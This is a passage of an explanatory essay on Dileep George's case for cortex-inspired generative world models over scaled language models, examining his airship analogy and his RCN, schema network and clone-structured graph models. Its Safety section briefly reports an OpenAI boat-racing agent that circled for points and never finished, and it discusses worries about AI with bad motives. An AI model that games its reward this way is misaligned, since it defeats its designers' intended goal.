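# Dileep George's case for brain-inspired world models over scaled language models

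## What George objects to and what he proposes instead

Dileep George is an engineer and neuroscientist who works on artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means machines with human-like general intelligence. In 2005 he and Jeff Hawkins co-founded Numenta, where he helped develop Hierarchical Temporal Memory, a theory of how the neocortex (the outer layer of the mammalian brain) learns. In 2010 he co-founded Vicarious, which built vision and robotics software based on ideas from neuroscience. Alphabet bought Vicarious in 2022. According to George's website, Alphabet merged the robotics business into its subsidiary Intrinsic and moved the research team to DeepMind. Since February 2026 he has led AI research at the Astera Institute. He thinks the dominant approach to AI lacks something that brains have, and that making the systems bigger will not add it.

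The dominant approach to AI is the large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on very large amounts of text, mainly to predict the next token (a word or part of one). Developers then usually train it further on feedback and tasks. Scaling means improving a model mainly by adding parameters, data and computation while keeping its basic design the same.

George's alternative starts from a generative model, which describes how hidden causes produce observations. Write z for the causes and x for what the senses register. The model holds p(z), the probability of each cause beforehand, and p(x | z), the probability of an observation if that cause is at work. Bayes' rule then runs the model backwards, from observation to cause:

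p(z | x) ∝ p(x | z) p(z)

The causes are latent variables, which are quantities that a system can't observe directly and must infer, such as its own location in a room. An LLM is also "generative" in the everyday sense that it produces text, but its designers specify no hidden causes. It computes the probability of the next token given all the earlier ones, and any representation of the causes behind the text has to form in the network during training.

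A world model is an internal model that lets a system predict what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. A system generalizes robustly if it maintains its performance when conditions differ from those in training. Data efficiency is how little experience a system needs to reach a given level of performance. It depends on which stage of learning is meant, since an LLM needs an enormous amount of text for its initial training but may then pick up a new task from a few examples.

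### The airship comparison

George presented his objection to a wide audience at AI Debate 3, an online event held on 23 December 2022. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, hosted it with Vincent Boucher of Montreal.AI. The topic was AGI, which *City academic participates in the Montreal.AI debate* (Stevenson, 2023) describes as a machine that combines many human-like kinds of reasoning. Marcus wrote in *An epic AI Debate* that no summary could cover the whole event, but that Tiernan Ray's long report for ZDNET came close. The account of the debate below relies on Ray's report.

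Three weeks after ChatGPT's release, George gave his audience two dates, 1903 for the first aeroplane and 1919 for the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, and asked them to guess the year the Hindenburg, a German passenger airship, burned. It was 1937, which he thought should surprise people because it was so long after the aeroplane had been shown to work. He wanted his listeners to distinguish "scaling up" current programs from understanding the "fundamental differences between current models and human-like intelligence."

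He returned to the comparison in a blog post of 30 March 2023, *Welcome to the exciting dirigibles era of AI* (a dirigible is a steerable airship). The person who started a thread of the same title on Numenta's forum summarized the post as a recipe: scale up, add power, and don't worry much about how natural flight works. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AGI, interprets the comparison as casting OpenAI and its rivals as the big zeppelin companies, and George and others like him as the Wright brothers, whose machine does far worse for now but wins later.

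The history is sound. Hugo Eckener's airships logged over a million miles in transatlantic service with a perfect record, according to Lienhard, an engineer at the University of Houston. Around 1930, the airship was the right choice for a passenger who wanted to cross the ocean by air, but it would have been a mistake to bet on airships as the future of air travel. So the commercial success of LLMs is poor evidence that nothing will replace them.

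But airships had a limit that anyone could calculate. A cubic metre of air at sea level weighs about 1.2 kilograms, so even a perfect vacuum could lift no more than that. Hydrogen lifts roughly 1.1 kilograms and helium about 1.0, and that lift has to carry the frame, engines, fuel and cargo. The engineer Bill Hammack told 99% Invisible, a design podcast, that hydrogen was the only choice for a commercial airship despite the fire risk, because helium could not carry the payload. Nobody has a similar formula for the limits of next-token prediction. Byrnes also expects LLMs to level off before they become transformative, but he notes that George says so with far more confidence than he does. The airship story doesn't justify that confidence, because it shows only that a leading technology can lose to a rival that looks worse, not that LLMs will.

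The airship comparison has other weaknesses. No airship helped to design an aeroplane, but LLMs might help to invent whatever succeeds them. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 survey of rival approaches, raises this possibility. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who now runs Convergent Research, told the magazine that he doubts it will happen soon. The Wrights also needed a working machine, and George's candidates for one are three models that his teams built: the recursive cortical network (RCN) for vision, the schema network for games, and the clone-structured cognitive graph (CSCG) for maps.

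### What the cortex would supply

The positive half of the case is older than ChatGPT. George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020), in *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense*, start from the No Free Lunch theorem of David Wolpert and William Macready. Let f range over all possible problems, let a₁ and a₂ be any two search algorithms, and let d be the results an algorithm has seen after m tries. Then

Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

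No algorithm beats any other when performance is averaged over every possible problem. An algorithm that learns fast in some domain therefore does so because its assumptions, called inductive biases, fit that domain. Adding assumptions makes learning easier but shrinks the set of problems the algorithm can solve. George and colleagues want the "Goldilocks" set of assumptions, specific enough to make learning quick and general enough to cover what people do well. They take the brain as proof that such a set exists.

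The theorem supports the argument less than its place at the start suggests. It weights all problems equally, including those with no structure at all, whereas the real world has structure. It implies that a fast learner must have some suitable assumptions, but not which ones, or that an engineer must put them in by hand. Such assumptions evolved in the genome, and a network might acquire useful ones in its initial training and then learn new tasks quickly.

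George partly granted this at the debate. When Marcus asked the linguist Noam Chomsky how much of the mind is innate, Chomsky answered that nearly all of it is and that data contributes almost nothing. George argued for less innate structure. He said the structure of the world lets a learner model it by repeatedly applying a few assumptions, "maybe less than half a dozen". He did not list them, but said space need not be one, since a learner can derive it from sequences of sensations and actions. He added that deep learning models also contain such assumptions, though they cannot be observed directly.

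In *Working towards human-level intelligence*, a set of slides from his Vicarious years, George defines intelligence as the ability "to model the world and to act on it". He points out that an animal can act without modelling, and that dinosaurs did very well with walnut-sized brains. This "old brain" learning trains a function from stimulus to response. In the 2020 article, he and his colleagues compare each deep learning network to an animal fitted to its niche, such as a frog that is very good at catching flies. George looks to the neocortex because, on their account, general intelligence came with that new architecture, and no collection of specialised circuits would have produced it.

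They also stress that the neocortex is largely uniform. The regions that handle sight, touch, movement and language consist of similar columns of cells, which suggests that they all work on the same principles. Researchers call this conjecture the common cortical algorithm. If it holds, the cortex is much easier to reverse-engineer than it looks, and a better place to start than a worm or a wasp, whose circuits may be clever solutions specific to those animals.

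I would expect an advocate of scaling to like this passage.

The same facts about the cortex can also be used to argue for scaling language models, so the remaining dispute is over which algorithm to scale. George and colleagues write that mammals and humans gained most of their new abilities through an expansion of the cortical sheet, that is, by scaling a uniform design. A transformer, the network design behind LLMs, is also a stack of near-identical layers. Byrnes remarks that the idea of one scaled-up algorithm doing many different jobs used to surprise people but no longer does.

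George and colleagues propose "triangulation" to decide which facts about the brain matter. A feature of the brain counts if it matches some regularity in the world and also makes a computation more efficient. For example, the visual cortex handles outlines and surfaces in partly separate streams. Objects are well described as an outline plus a texture, and a model that separates the two can learn a shape once and recognise it in any colour. A feature that passes only one of these tests may be an accident of biology. Even when a feature passes both, they want to see the idea work in a model that solves a real problem.

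### Common sense as simulation

The model they have in mind must support common sense. People told that "Sally hammered the nail into the floor" know that the nail was vertical, though nobody said so. George and colleagues think that people work this out by simulating the scene, and that most of the knowledge they need for this is in the visual and motor systems and was never verbal. George made the same case at the debate, where he said that language controls the simulation and that a conversation is one person's attempt to run a simulation in someone else's head. In posts he later shared from a Simons Institute workshop, George grants that LLMs understand, but in a way "very different" from people.

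A model suited to this purpose must be built from objects and parts that can be recombined, keep properties such as shape and appearance separate, and answer questions it wasn't trained on. It must also let context override sensory evidence. In an example from George and colleagues, a group of strokes in a handwritten word looks like an "m" but fits the neighbouring letters better as "un". The model must then reject "m", despite the strong local evidence for it. This is the backward use of Bayes' rule described above, in which possible causes compete to explain the same strokes.

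George and his colleagues would keep neural networks. They say that such networks excel at approximating functions but do not natively support building models, inferring the best explanation or reasoning about causes. They expect AGI to combine gradient-based training with graphical models (networks of variables with explicit dependencies), program learning and structure search. They admit that learning complex graphical models remains hard. They also reject the popular division of labour in which a neural network perceives and a symbolic program reasons on top. At the debate, David Ferrucci, who had led IBM's Watson project, described something closer to that division, with a language model proposing hypotheses and causal models reasoning over them (reprinted in New Savanna's *ZDNET's report on AI Debate 3*, 2022). George thinks reasoning has to be part of perception itself, as it is with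 the "m".

LLMs now easily answer questions like the one about Sally's nail, but George and colleagues argued in 2020 that solving a task very well is no sign of intelligence. For each task that an AGI can do, they wrote, one should expect some non-AGI system to do it better. That is reasonable for chess. Applied without limit, the argument would protect their view from any result, so it matters a lot which tests they accept. Those tests are model-building, data efficiency and strong generalization.

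Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, raised a different difficulty at the debate. He said that separate networks that predict consequences and run mental simulations date from the 1980s and 1990s, and that mostly the price of computation held them back. If he is right, one can accept everything George says about simulation and still build the simulator from ordinary neural networks.

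### Astera's programme

In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) announced on 25 February that Astera would support the work with over $1 billion in the coming decade. Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, George's co-author in 2020, came with him from DeepMind to lead research on world models with layers of latent variables. They work alongside the neuroscientist Doris Tsao, whose programme Astera (2025) had promised more than $600 million over ten years. The plan is to use findings about the brain to guide the engineering, and engineering problems to find new questions for the neuroscientists.

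McCaleb lists what he thinks current systems lack: planning over long sequences of actions, learning continuously from experience, learning from a handful of examples, and generalizing robustly. The point about planning has become outdated fastest. Transformer, though sympathetic to the dissenters, describes LLMs as able to carry out many long and complicated tasks without human oversight, though not reliably. McCaleb expects scaling to keep producing remarkable results, but he objects that commercial money is concentrated in one approach, which may trap the field in a local optimum. On its *Neuro-AI* page, Astera also raises energy use, since a brain runs on about the power of a light bulb, and promises to measure progress on tasks where people still do much better than the best AI.

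### The argument in steps

Put together, the case runs roughly as follows.

1. A system learns efficiently only if its assumptions fit the domain.
2. The everyday world is regular enough for a few general assumptions to suffice.
3. The neocortex embodies such assumptions, and because it is largely uniform, researchers can hope to find them.
4. Human-like general intelligence requires a world model that a system can question in many ways, including about actions it has never taken.
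5. LLMs do not have such a model, and more parameters, data and computation will not give them one.
6. Therefore scaling LLMs will not by itself produce human-like general intelligence, and researchers should build structured generative models on principles from the cortex.

Premises 1 and 2 are fairly safe. Premise 3 is a serious conjecture. Most of the disagreement is over premise 5, on which the evidence is mixed. *Transformer* describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained a small GPT-style model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found that its internal activity represented the state of the board. In a later experiment, transformers learned to predict driving directions in New York almost flawlessly, but their implicit map of the city contained impossible streets. So a next-token predictor can form a world model, but that model can be wrong even when the predictions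 are good.

The word "human-like" in the conclusion also matters because definitions of AGI differ. George and colleagues define it as an artificial version of human general intelligence. Jeff Clune, another speaker at the debate, defined it as the ability to do more than half of economically valuable human work, so a system could meet his definition without meeting George's.

People who cite George also tend to conflate three claims of very different strength. The strongest is that LLMs cannot reach general intelligence. A weaker one is that they may reach it but use more data and energy than necessary. The weakest is that other approaches deserve more effort than they receive.

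| Statement | What it supports |
| --- | --- |
| Airship comparison, 2022 and 2023 | Neglect |
| A "handful of assumptions", 2022 | Inefficiency |
| Common sense as simulation, 2020 and 2022 | Impossibility, but only for systems that learn from text alone |
| George and colleagues on feed-forward networks, 2020 | Impossibility, for networks without feedback |
| LLMs understand in a "very different" way | None of the three, since a different route can lead to equal ability |
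| McCaleb's announcement, 2026 | Neglect and inefficiency |

George comes closest to a flat claim of impossibility in the entry on feed-forward networks, in which signals pass only from input to output. He and his colleagues write that it is easy to show that such networks lack key elements of AGI. An LLM is feed-forward while it computes a single token, but it then reads its own output back in before computing the next, so applying the point to LLMs would need further argument. The claim of neglect is much easier to defend and is enough to justify Astera's spending, but it is not enough to support the conclusion in step 6.

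### Safety

McCaleb also claims that biological principles could lead to systems "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive." A machine might perceive as people do without wanting what they want, and Byrnes disagrees with George over this problem. He shares George's doubts about LLMs and his belief in a common cortical algorithm. But he places the drives behind human kindness mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, so fully understanding the cortex would let engineers build a powerful world model without showing them how to give it good motives. If someone fixed the reward of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, at zero, he writes, it would produce random moves forever and never become benevolent. He wants researchers to solve the problem of motives before they work out the cortex's learning algorithm. George told Faggella, in *Keep Strong AI as a Tool, Not a Successor*,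 that strong AI should remain a tool, and by Byrnes's account he expects people to notice problems and adapt as the technology develops. Byrnes replies that companies can profit from systems that care nothing for human welfare, and may keep running them after the danger is clear. Marblestone, who edited the 2020 article for its journal, told Transformer that a neuroscience-based approach "might be pretty dangerous". LLMs absorb a rough average of human values from their training text, which developers can adjust, whereas a system that learns only from its own rewards may develop any values at all. In an early OpenAI experiment, agents in a boat-racing game circled for points and never finished the race. Marblestone's warning applies most directly to reinforcement learning from scratch and less to world models as such, but a world model also needs goals if it is to act. Astera treats the question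 as open. Its *Neuro & AGI* page describes "a real risk" that AI could destroy what humans care about, and lists AI safety as a separate effort alongside neuroscience and engineering.

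## Learning from few examples: recursive cortical networks and schema networks

Two models that Vicarious published in 2017, the recursive cortical network (RCN) and the schema network, can be used to check George's claim that the right assumptions reduce the amount of data a model needs. George and eleven co-authors presented the RCN in the *Science* paper *A generative model for vision that trains with high data efficiency*.

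### How an RCN represents a shape

An RCN is a generative model of images, with objects and their parts as the hidden causes. *A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference* (George, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2025) matches each part of the model to the anatomy of the visual system.

The model represents contours and surfaces separately. Its surface part divides the image into small patches, with neighbouring patches likely to look alike unless a contour runs between them. The primary visual cortex has a similar division, in which columns called interblobs respond mainly to oriented contours and columns called blobs respond to patches of surface.

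The contours form a hierarchy of features. Each feature is either on or off, and it is on only when all of its parts are present. A square, for example, needs four corners, and each corner needs four short line segments. The hierarchy follows the layout of the visual cortex, where neurons in the first area respond to local edges, those in later areas to contours and parts of objects, and those in the inferotemporal cortex to whole objects.

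Each part is a pool, a variable whose value is one of several versions of the part, such as the same segment shifted slightly to one side. This lets the model recognize slightly bent letters, which it would miss if every part had to be in one exact place. Pools correspond to the complex cells of the visual cortex, which respond to an edge anywhere within a small region.

But pools that choose independently can pull a shape to pieces. Take a horizontal line made of three fragments, each of which can shift up or down by −1, 0 or +1. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 shapes, including broken ones such as (−1, +1, −1). Now add lateral connections, which let neighbouring fragments differ by at most 1:

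- With the middle fragment at 0, each neighbour can take any of three positions, which gives 9 shapes.
- With the middle fragment at +1, each neighbour has two positions left, which gives 4.
- With the middle fragment at −1, there are another 4.

The total is 17. The ten lost shapes were broken lines, each with a jump of 2 somewhere, so the straight, sloping and gently bent lines remain.

The rule still allows a kink such as (0, +1, 0). No rule about neighbouring pairs can forbid it without also forbidding good shapes, because (0, +1, +1) contains the same step up and (+1, +1, 0) contains the same step down. The RCN therefore keeps several copies of a feature, each with its own lateral connections, so that the permitted combinations depend on the larger shape the feature belongs to.

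Neurons in the upper layers of the visual cortex have long sideways connections to columns that prefer similar orientations, and they respond more strongly to a bar when other bars line up with it. George and colleagues link the copies to neurons that descend from the same parent cell and prefer the same orientation.

### How it recognises one

Recognition starts with a fast upward pass. Evidence travels from line segments to corners to whole letters, with some short-range checking between neighbours. This produces a set of candidate objects, and at this stage one stroke can support several of them.

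A downward pass then starts from the strongest candidates, computes where their parts should be, and makes the candidates compete for the strokes they share. The 2025 article has a small example with three features and three pixels. Feature a turns on pixels 1 and 2, feature b turns on all three, and feature c turns on pixels 2 and 3. If all three pixels are on, the upward pass finds support for all three features. Suppose each feature has a prior probability of 0.1. Then "b alone" has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081, while "a and c without b" has 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. The first explanation is nine times as likely, so b stays on and the other two go off, an effect statisticians call explaining away.

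The same calculation handles overlapping letters. If part of an A is missing and a B lies in front of it, the model treats the missing part as unknown. If nothing lies in front, the gap is evidence against the A. Similarly, people recognise a partly covered object more easily than one with the same portions erased.

Both passes have possible counterparts in the brain's anatomy. A direct route runs from the upper layers of one cortical area to the next, which would suit the fast upward pass. Feedback connections run in the opposite direction, and George and colleagues propose that the thalamus, which relays signals between cortical areas, settles the competition between candidates. They call this mapping a starting point. It shows that the brain could run something like an RCN. The model also reproduces some visual illusions it wasn't trained on, such as contours that people see where there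 are none, but this doesn't establish that the brain works the same way.

The passes use belief propagation, in which neighbouring variables repeatedly exchange messages about their probabilities. In a network with loops, such as an RCN, this method is not guaranteed to give a correct or even approximately correct answer. George and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the order of the messages made a large difference, and that they took this order from the timing of activity in the cortex.

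### Reading CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that websites use to tell people from programs, and in 2017 it was often a string of distorted letters. Vicarious chose CAPTCHAs as a test of vision because people can read a new style without practice. *Common Sense, Cortex, and CAPTCHA* (2017), from Vicarious, reports that one RCN model solved 66.6% of puzzles from Google's reCAPTCHA, 64.4% from BotDetect, 57.4% from Yahoo and 57.1% from PayPal. Tuning a model to a single style raised accuracy to as much as 90%. Security researchers consider a scheme broken if a program can solve 1% of its puzzles, but human accuracy is a more useful comparison for a test of vision. Inside Science gives that as 87.4% on reCAPTCHA.

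For reCAPTCHA, the model trained on only five clean examples of each character in the Georgia typeface and no puzzles, as Motherboard reported in *This Machine Kills CAPTCHAs*. For comparison, Vicarious trained a convolutional neural network, which applies the same small filters across an image, on 2.3 million images of actual CAPTCHA strings, and it reached 89.9% accuracy.

Simanaitis (2017), in *GOTCHA, CAPTCHA!*, quotes the *Science* paper's figure of a 50,000-fold difference in training data. The ratio seems to count characters, not images. Five examples of each of the 52 capital and small letters make 260 characters. If each puzzle has about six letters, 2.3 million puzzles contain nearly 14 million characters, roughly 50,000 times as many.

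The neural network was more accurate than the RCN on the puzzles it had trained for, and slightly above the human figure. But when Vicarious made new images with the letters further apart, even a slight increase in spacing severely reduced the network's accuracy, while the RCN stayed accurate. This is the best evidence in the study for robust generalization, because spacing has nothing to do with what a letter is. The test is narrow, though, because the network had learned from strings in the original style, and an engineer who knew that spacing would vary could have varied it in the training images.

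Four years earlier, a team at Google had done far better on reCAPTCHA. *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues, 2013) describes a network with nine convolutional layers trained on millions of CAPTCHA images. It correctly transcribed 99.8% of 100,000 test images from the hardest category of reCAPTCHA.

Google's 99.8% and the RCN's 66.6% aren't comparable because the two tests measured different things. Google's network trained on labelled puzzles like those in its test, whereas the RCN had to generalise from clean letters to distorted ones. Google also used single cropped words from its own collection, while Vicarious used puzzles on which people scored only 87.4%, partly because some have more than one reasonable reading. Goodfellow and colleagues did not test their CAPTCHA network on other companies'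 styles or on altered spacing, so their results don't show how well it would have done.

Their network does count against one part of George's case. It located, separated and read the characters in a single upward pass, with no feedback, so a machine trained on enough examples can read crowded text without explaining anything away. The RCN's feedback may be what allows it to do this after training on 260 letters.

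Luis von Ahn, who created the CAPTCHA, was cautious about Vicarious' early claims. He said in Popular Science's *Software Learns To Crack CAPTCHAs* that breaking a CAPTCHA "does not imply the thing thinks like a human", but added that the company might be on the right track.

### Generating the training data instead

Another way to use a generative model of CAPTCHAs is to produce training data for an ordinary neural network. A programmer writes a program that picks letters, a typeface and distortions, then draws the puzzle. The program can produce unlimited labelled images for the network to learn from.

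In the notation of the previous section, the program draws causes z from p(z) and an image x from p(x | z). The network outputs an estimate q(z | x) of the causes, and training raises the average of log q(z | x) over the generated pairs. This average is highest when q(z | x) equals p(z | x), the posterior given by Bayes' rule. So the network learns to approximate in one quick pass what an RCN computes by passing messages up and down.

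*Inference Compilation and Universal Probabilistic Programming* (2016) describes networks trained this way for several CAPTCHA styles. The researchers had to adjust the program's assumptions when they moved from generated images to real ones from the web, a difficulty known as the synthetic gap. *Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning* (2017) reports accuracy comparable to the deep learning results of the time, with a separate network for each style. Those networks were also brittle, and the researchers made them more robust by improving the program that drew the images.

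This makes the 50,000-fold figure much less important in practice, because a network's need for millions of labelled images hardly matters if they are easy to produce. But the method only works where someone can write a program that generates realistic images, which is much easier for CAPTCHAs than for a kitchen. It also gives up the ability to use one model for several tasks, which George cares about. The same RCN can recognise letters, segment them and fill in their hidden parts, whereas a network trained to name letters can't identify which pixels belong to which letter unless someone trains it for that too.

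### Beyond letters

In the *Science* paper, George and his co-authors also report that the RCN beat deep networks at reading text in photographs with 300 times less training data. There is less evidence for other kinds of image. Simanaitis describes the model picking out several real objects against random backgrounds, and the 2020 article shows it parsing one real-world image. These demonstrations are useful, but they don't show that the RCN can match ordinary networks on the full variety of natural photographs.

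The 2025 article doesn't close the gap, since it is about the brain and relies on the model's earlier performance. George and colleagues still list depth from two eyes and learning from how images change over time as future work. They also mention that in the current version, a lower level can't switch on a part unless the level above has already proposed it. This restriction is workable for an alphabet but a handicap in a scene full of things the model has never learned.

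The Omniglot challenge is a broader test of learning from few examples, using handwritten characters. A system gets one example of each of 20 characters from the same alphabet and must classify new drawings of them. The challenge also includes tasks such as producing new examples and dividing a character into parts. The RCN can draw new versions of a character from one example.

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, found notable progress on classification, partly on easier versions of the task, but concluded that recent methods were still far from learning concepts as people do. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) reported that deep networks had been unable to reach human-level classification within an alphabet without heavy data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images). So George's diagnosis of deep learning held up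 on this test for several years after 2017. Neither assessment is evidence about the large models of 2025 and 2026, which are trained on vast numbers of images before being given a new character.

### Schema networks

An RCN can find the objects in an image but cannot predict what they will do next. The schema network makes that prediction. In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver, George and colleagues tested it on Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks.

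The model describes the game as a set of objects with attributes such as position and type, each either on or off. A schema is a rule about cause and effect. It fires when all its conditions hold, and several rules can predict the same result:

rule = condition₁ AND condition₂ AND … AND action

attribute at the next step = rule₁ OR rule₂ OR … OR persistence

The persistence term keeps an object where it is when no rule predicts a move. Each rule is a template, so "a ball that touches a brick earns a point" applies to any brick anywhere on the screen, and the model needn't relearn it when the bricks move.

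To learn the rules, the algorithm compares each object and its surroundings at one moment with what happened at the next. It looks for the rule set that minimises

share of wrong predictions + C × number of conditions

where C sets the price of complexity. Finding the best set is computationally intractable except in very small games, so the algorithm adds one rule at a time. It accepts only rules that never gave a false alarm in the data and that explain something the earlier rules missed.

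To plan, the model first works forwards to find rewards that might be reachable within a limited number of steps. It takes the earliest one as its goal and traces the causes back to an action: the ball must hit a brick, so it must be moving upwards, so it must have met the paddle, so the paddle must move left now. If it finds no consistent chain, it tries another reward. It also searches for ways to avoid penalties. It then takes the actions it has found and plans again.

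Kansky and colleagues compared the model with A3C, a leading reinforcement learning method that learns which action to take without learning a model of the game. They trained both systems on ordinary Breakout layouts and tested them on altered ones without further training. In one version, the paddle sat a few pixels higher. In others, a wall blocked the middle of the screen, the target bricks reappeared in random places, or the player had to keep three balls in play. For the last row of the table, both systems trained with good and bad bricks mixed at random and were tested with the good ones on one side and the bad ones on the other.

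| Average score | A3C, image only | A3C, image and objects | Schema network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher paddle | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Middle wall | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Random target | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |
| Good and bad bricks | −3.80 | 1.55 | 5.77 |

The comparison favored A3C in one respect, because its figures in the first four rows average the best two of five training runs, while the schema network's average all five. The gaps in those rows are large, but the lead of about 4 points in the last row is no bigger than the normal spread of the scores. In a separate test, Progressive Networks, an extension of A3C for carrying skills from one task to another, needed a good deal of extra practice to cope with the middle wall, while the schema network needed none.

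However, the schema network didn't have to identify the objects on the screen. Its input labeled every pixel that belonged to an object with the part it came from, such as a piece of the paddle. In the middle column, A3C got similar information, which helped it with the higher paddle and the three balls but hardly at all with the wall or the random target. So knowing the objects explains only part of the difference.

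The rest comes from having a correct model and planning with it. All these versions of the game keep the same physics, so a system that has learned the physics should be able to play them, unlike one that has memorised good moves for a single layout. This is an advantage of world models, but the tests don't show an advantage over neural networks in general, because Kansky and colleagues didn't test one that learns a model of the game and plans with it. Their game world also had no chance events and no uncertainty about where anything was. They planned to tackle continuous and unpredictable settings later.

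### Who supplied the structure?

The obvious criticism of both models is that they needed less data because people had already built knowledge into them. For the recursive cortical network, researchers decided that letters consist of contours, that parts can shift a little, and that Georgia was a good typeface to learn from. They also gave the schema network its objects.

George acknowledges that the model has built-in structure. He told Live Science (*Robot Cracks Those Curvy Captchas in Minutes*) that evolution built a "scaffold" over millions of years, and that Vicarious copied it so that the model could learn quickly. Convolutional networks have built-in structure too, because they are designed to treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in an image. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, supports the biological part of George's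 reply by arguing that most animal behaviour is encoded in the genome and doesn't come from clever learning. This is a reason to build in some structure, but it doesn't establish whether Vicarious chose the right one.

The better reply is that a few general assumptions can serve many purposes. George and colleagues argued in 2020 that the split between contours and surfaces applies beyond vision, because speech, video and shock waves also consist of smooth stretches separated by sudden breaks. Their assumptions also have a drawback, which at least shows that they are specific enough to be wrong. George expects a system of this kind to struggle with QR codes, as people do, while a convolutional network can learn them.

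The two models give this reply only modest support. George and colleagues list seven features of the brain that shaped the RCN, more than the "half a dozen" assumptions he later proposed for learning about the world in general, though some of the seven may be one principle in different forms. The schema network uses none of the RCN's machinery for contours, pools or surfaces. The two models share more abstract ideas, namely reusable parts and causes that compete to explain the same evidence. To show that a small set of assumptions carries over, George would need to make a specific device from vision work on a different problem. One candidate is the RCN's use of several copies of a feature for different contexts, which became the basis of his model of how animals learn maps.

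## Learning a map from a sequence: clone-structured cognitive graphs

An animal has to work out where it is from what it senses, but many places produce the same sensation, a problem called perceptual aliasing. One stretch of corridor looks like the next, and all the spots in the middle of an empty room look alike. The animal can tell such places apart only by what came before. The clone-structured cognitive graph (CSCG) learns a map from a sequence of sensations and actions by keeping several copies of each sensation for the different contexts in which it occurs, much as the RCN does with visual features.

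### From a hidden Markov model to clones

A hidden Markov model treats a sequence of observations x₁ … x_N as the product of hidden states z₁ … z_N. One table gives the probability of moving from each hidden state to every other, and another gives the probability of each observation in each state. The next state depends only on the present one. The probability of a sequence together with its hidden states is

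P(x₁ … x_N, z₁ … z_N) = P(z₁) × ∏ P(zₙ₊₁ | zₙ) × ∏ P(xₙ | zₙ)

George, Rikhye and colleagues (2021), in *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps*, restrict this model so that each hidden state produces exactly one observation. Several states can produce the same observation, and these are its clones. That fixes the second table in advance, and only the transitions remain to be learned. With the agent's actions a included, the probability becomes

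P(x₁ … x_N, a₁ … a_(N−1)) = Σ P(z₁) × ∏ P(zₙ₊₁, aₙ | zₙ)

where the sum runs over every z₁ among the clones of x₁, every z₂ among the clones of x₂, and so on.

Suppose the sequences A-B-C and D-B-E are equally common. If B has a single state, that state is the same after A as after D, so the model gives C and E a probability of 50% each. If B has two clones, A can lead to B₁ and then C, while D leads to B₂ and then E, so the clone determines the next letter.

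The model learns without labels which clone belongs to which context. It uses expectation-maximization, which alternates between two steps. The expectation step passes messages forwards and backwards along the training sequence to compute how probable each clone is at each moment. The maximization step then resets each transition probability to match how often that transition probably occurred in the sequence.

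In the example, suppose the random starting values slightly favour the correct routes. A goes to B₁ with probability 0.6 and B₁ goes to C with probability 0.6, as do D to B₂ and B₂ to E. For the sequence A-B-C, the route through B₁ has a weight of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and the route through B₂ has a weight of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. B₁'s share of the total is 0.36 / 0.52, or about 0.69, which replaces 0.6 as the probability. Further rounds raise it to 0.84, 0.96 and 0.998. If the probabilities all started at exactly 0.5, they would never change, so the starting values are random. Some starting values can still produce a poor map, and George and colleagues used 1,000 random restarts for their most complicated maze.

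Fixing the observations also greatly reduces the computation needed for learning. With 30 observations and 20 clones of each, the model has 600 states. Learning in an ordinary hidden Markov model involves 600 × 600 = 360,000 possible transitions at every step of the sequence. In a CSCG, the two observations on either side of a step leave only 20 × 20 = 400. Adding more kinds of observation doesn't raise this number, though it enlarges the table that the computer may have to store.

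To plan a route, the algorithm starts at the clone for the current position and sends messages outwards through the graph, one step at a time, until they reach the goal. A backward pass then recovers the actions that lead there. This is a small example of the mental simulation that George considers essential to common sense. If a door turns out to be blocked, the algorithm removes that connection and plans again without retraining.

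### Rooms, overlaps and shortcuts

In the simplest experiment, an agent wandered at random through a room of 48 places, each marked with one of only four colours. It received a stream of colours and action numbers, with no indication that action 1 meant "up" or that the room was two-dimensional. After 50,000 steps, the CSCG had recovered the layout. This supports George's remark at the 2022 debate that space need not be a built-in assumption. However, the learning took about a thousand visits to each place, so learning a first map this way is not especially data-efficient.

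Empty rooms are harder to learn because long stretches of the sequence are identical. The model learned a 6 × 8 room that had distinctive observations only near the walls, but in a 9 × 11 room it confused a few places in the middle.

Another test used two rooms that shared a 3 × 3 corner, and one room also contained a second patch that looked exactly like that corner. The agent explored each room separately. The CSCG joined the rooms at the shared corner and did not mistake the second patch for it. It could then plan routes between parts of the two rooms that the agent had never visited in a single walk.

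The shortcut experiment is the most relevant to learning from few examples. After training in one room, the agent entered another with the same layout but different observations, and took 20 steps along its edge. George and colleagues kept the transition graph from the first room and relearned only which observation each state produces. The model then found the shortest way back through places the agent had never visited, although it couldn't predict what the agent would see there.

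Planning with a CSCG works best when the agent knows where it is, so the agent also needs a sensible way to explore. *Integrating cognitive map learning and active inference for planning in ambiguous environments* (Van de Maele, Dhoedt and colleagues, 2023) compares a simple CSCG planner with one that also values actions for the information they bring. Both always reached the goal in an open room with distinctive corners. In a highly ambiguous maze, the information-seeking agent worked out its location faster. In a T-shaped maze where one wrong turn ended the trial, it succeeded more often because it checked a cue first.

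### Reusing a map by rebinding

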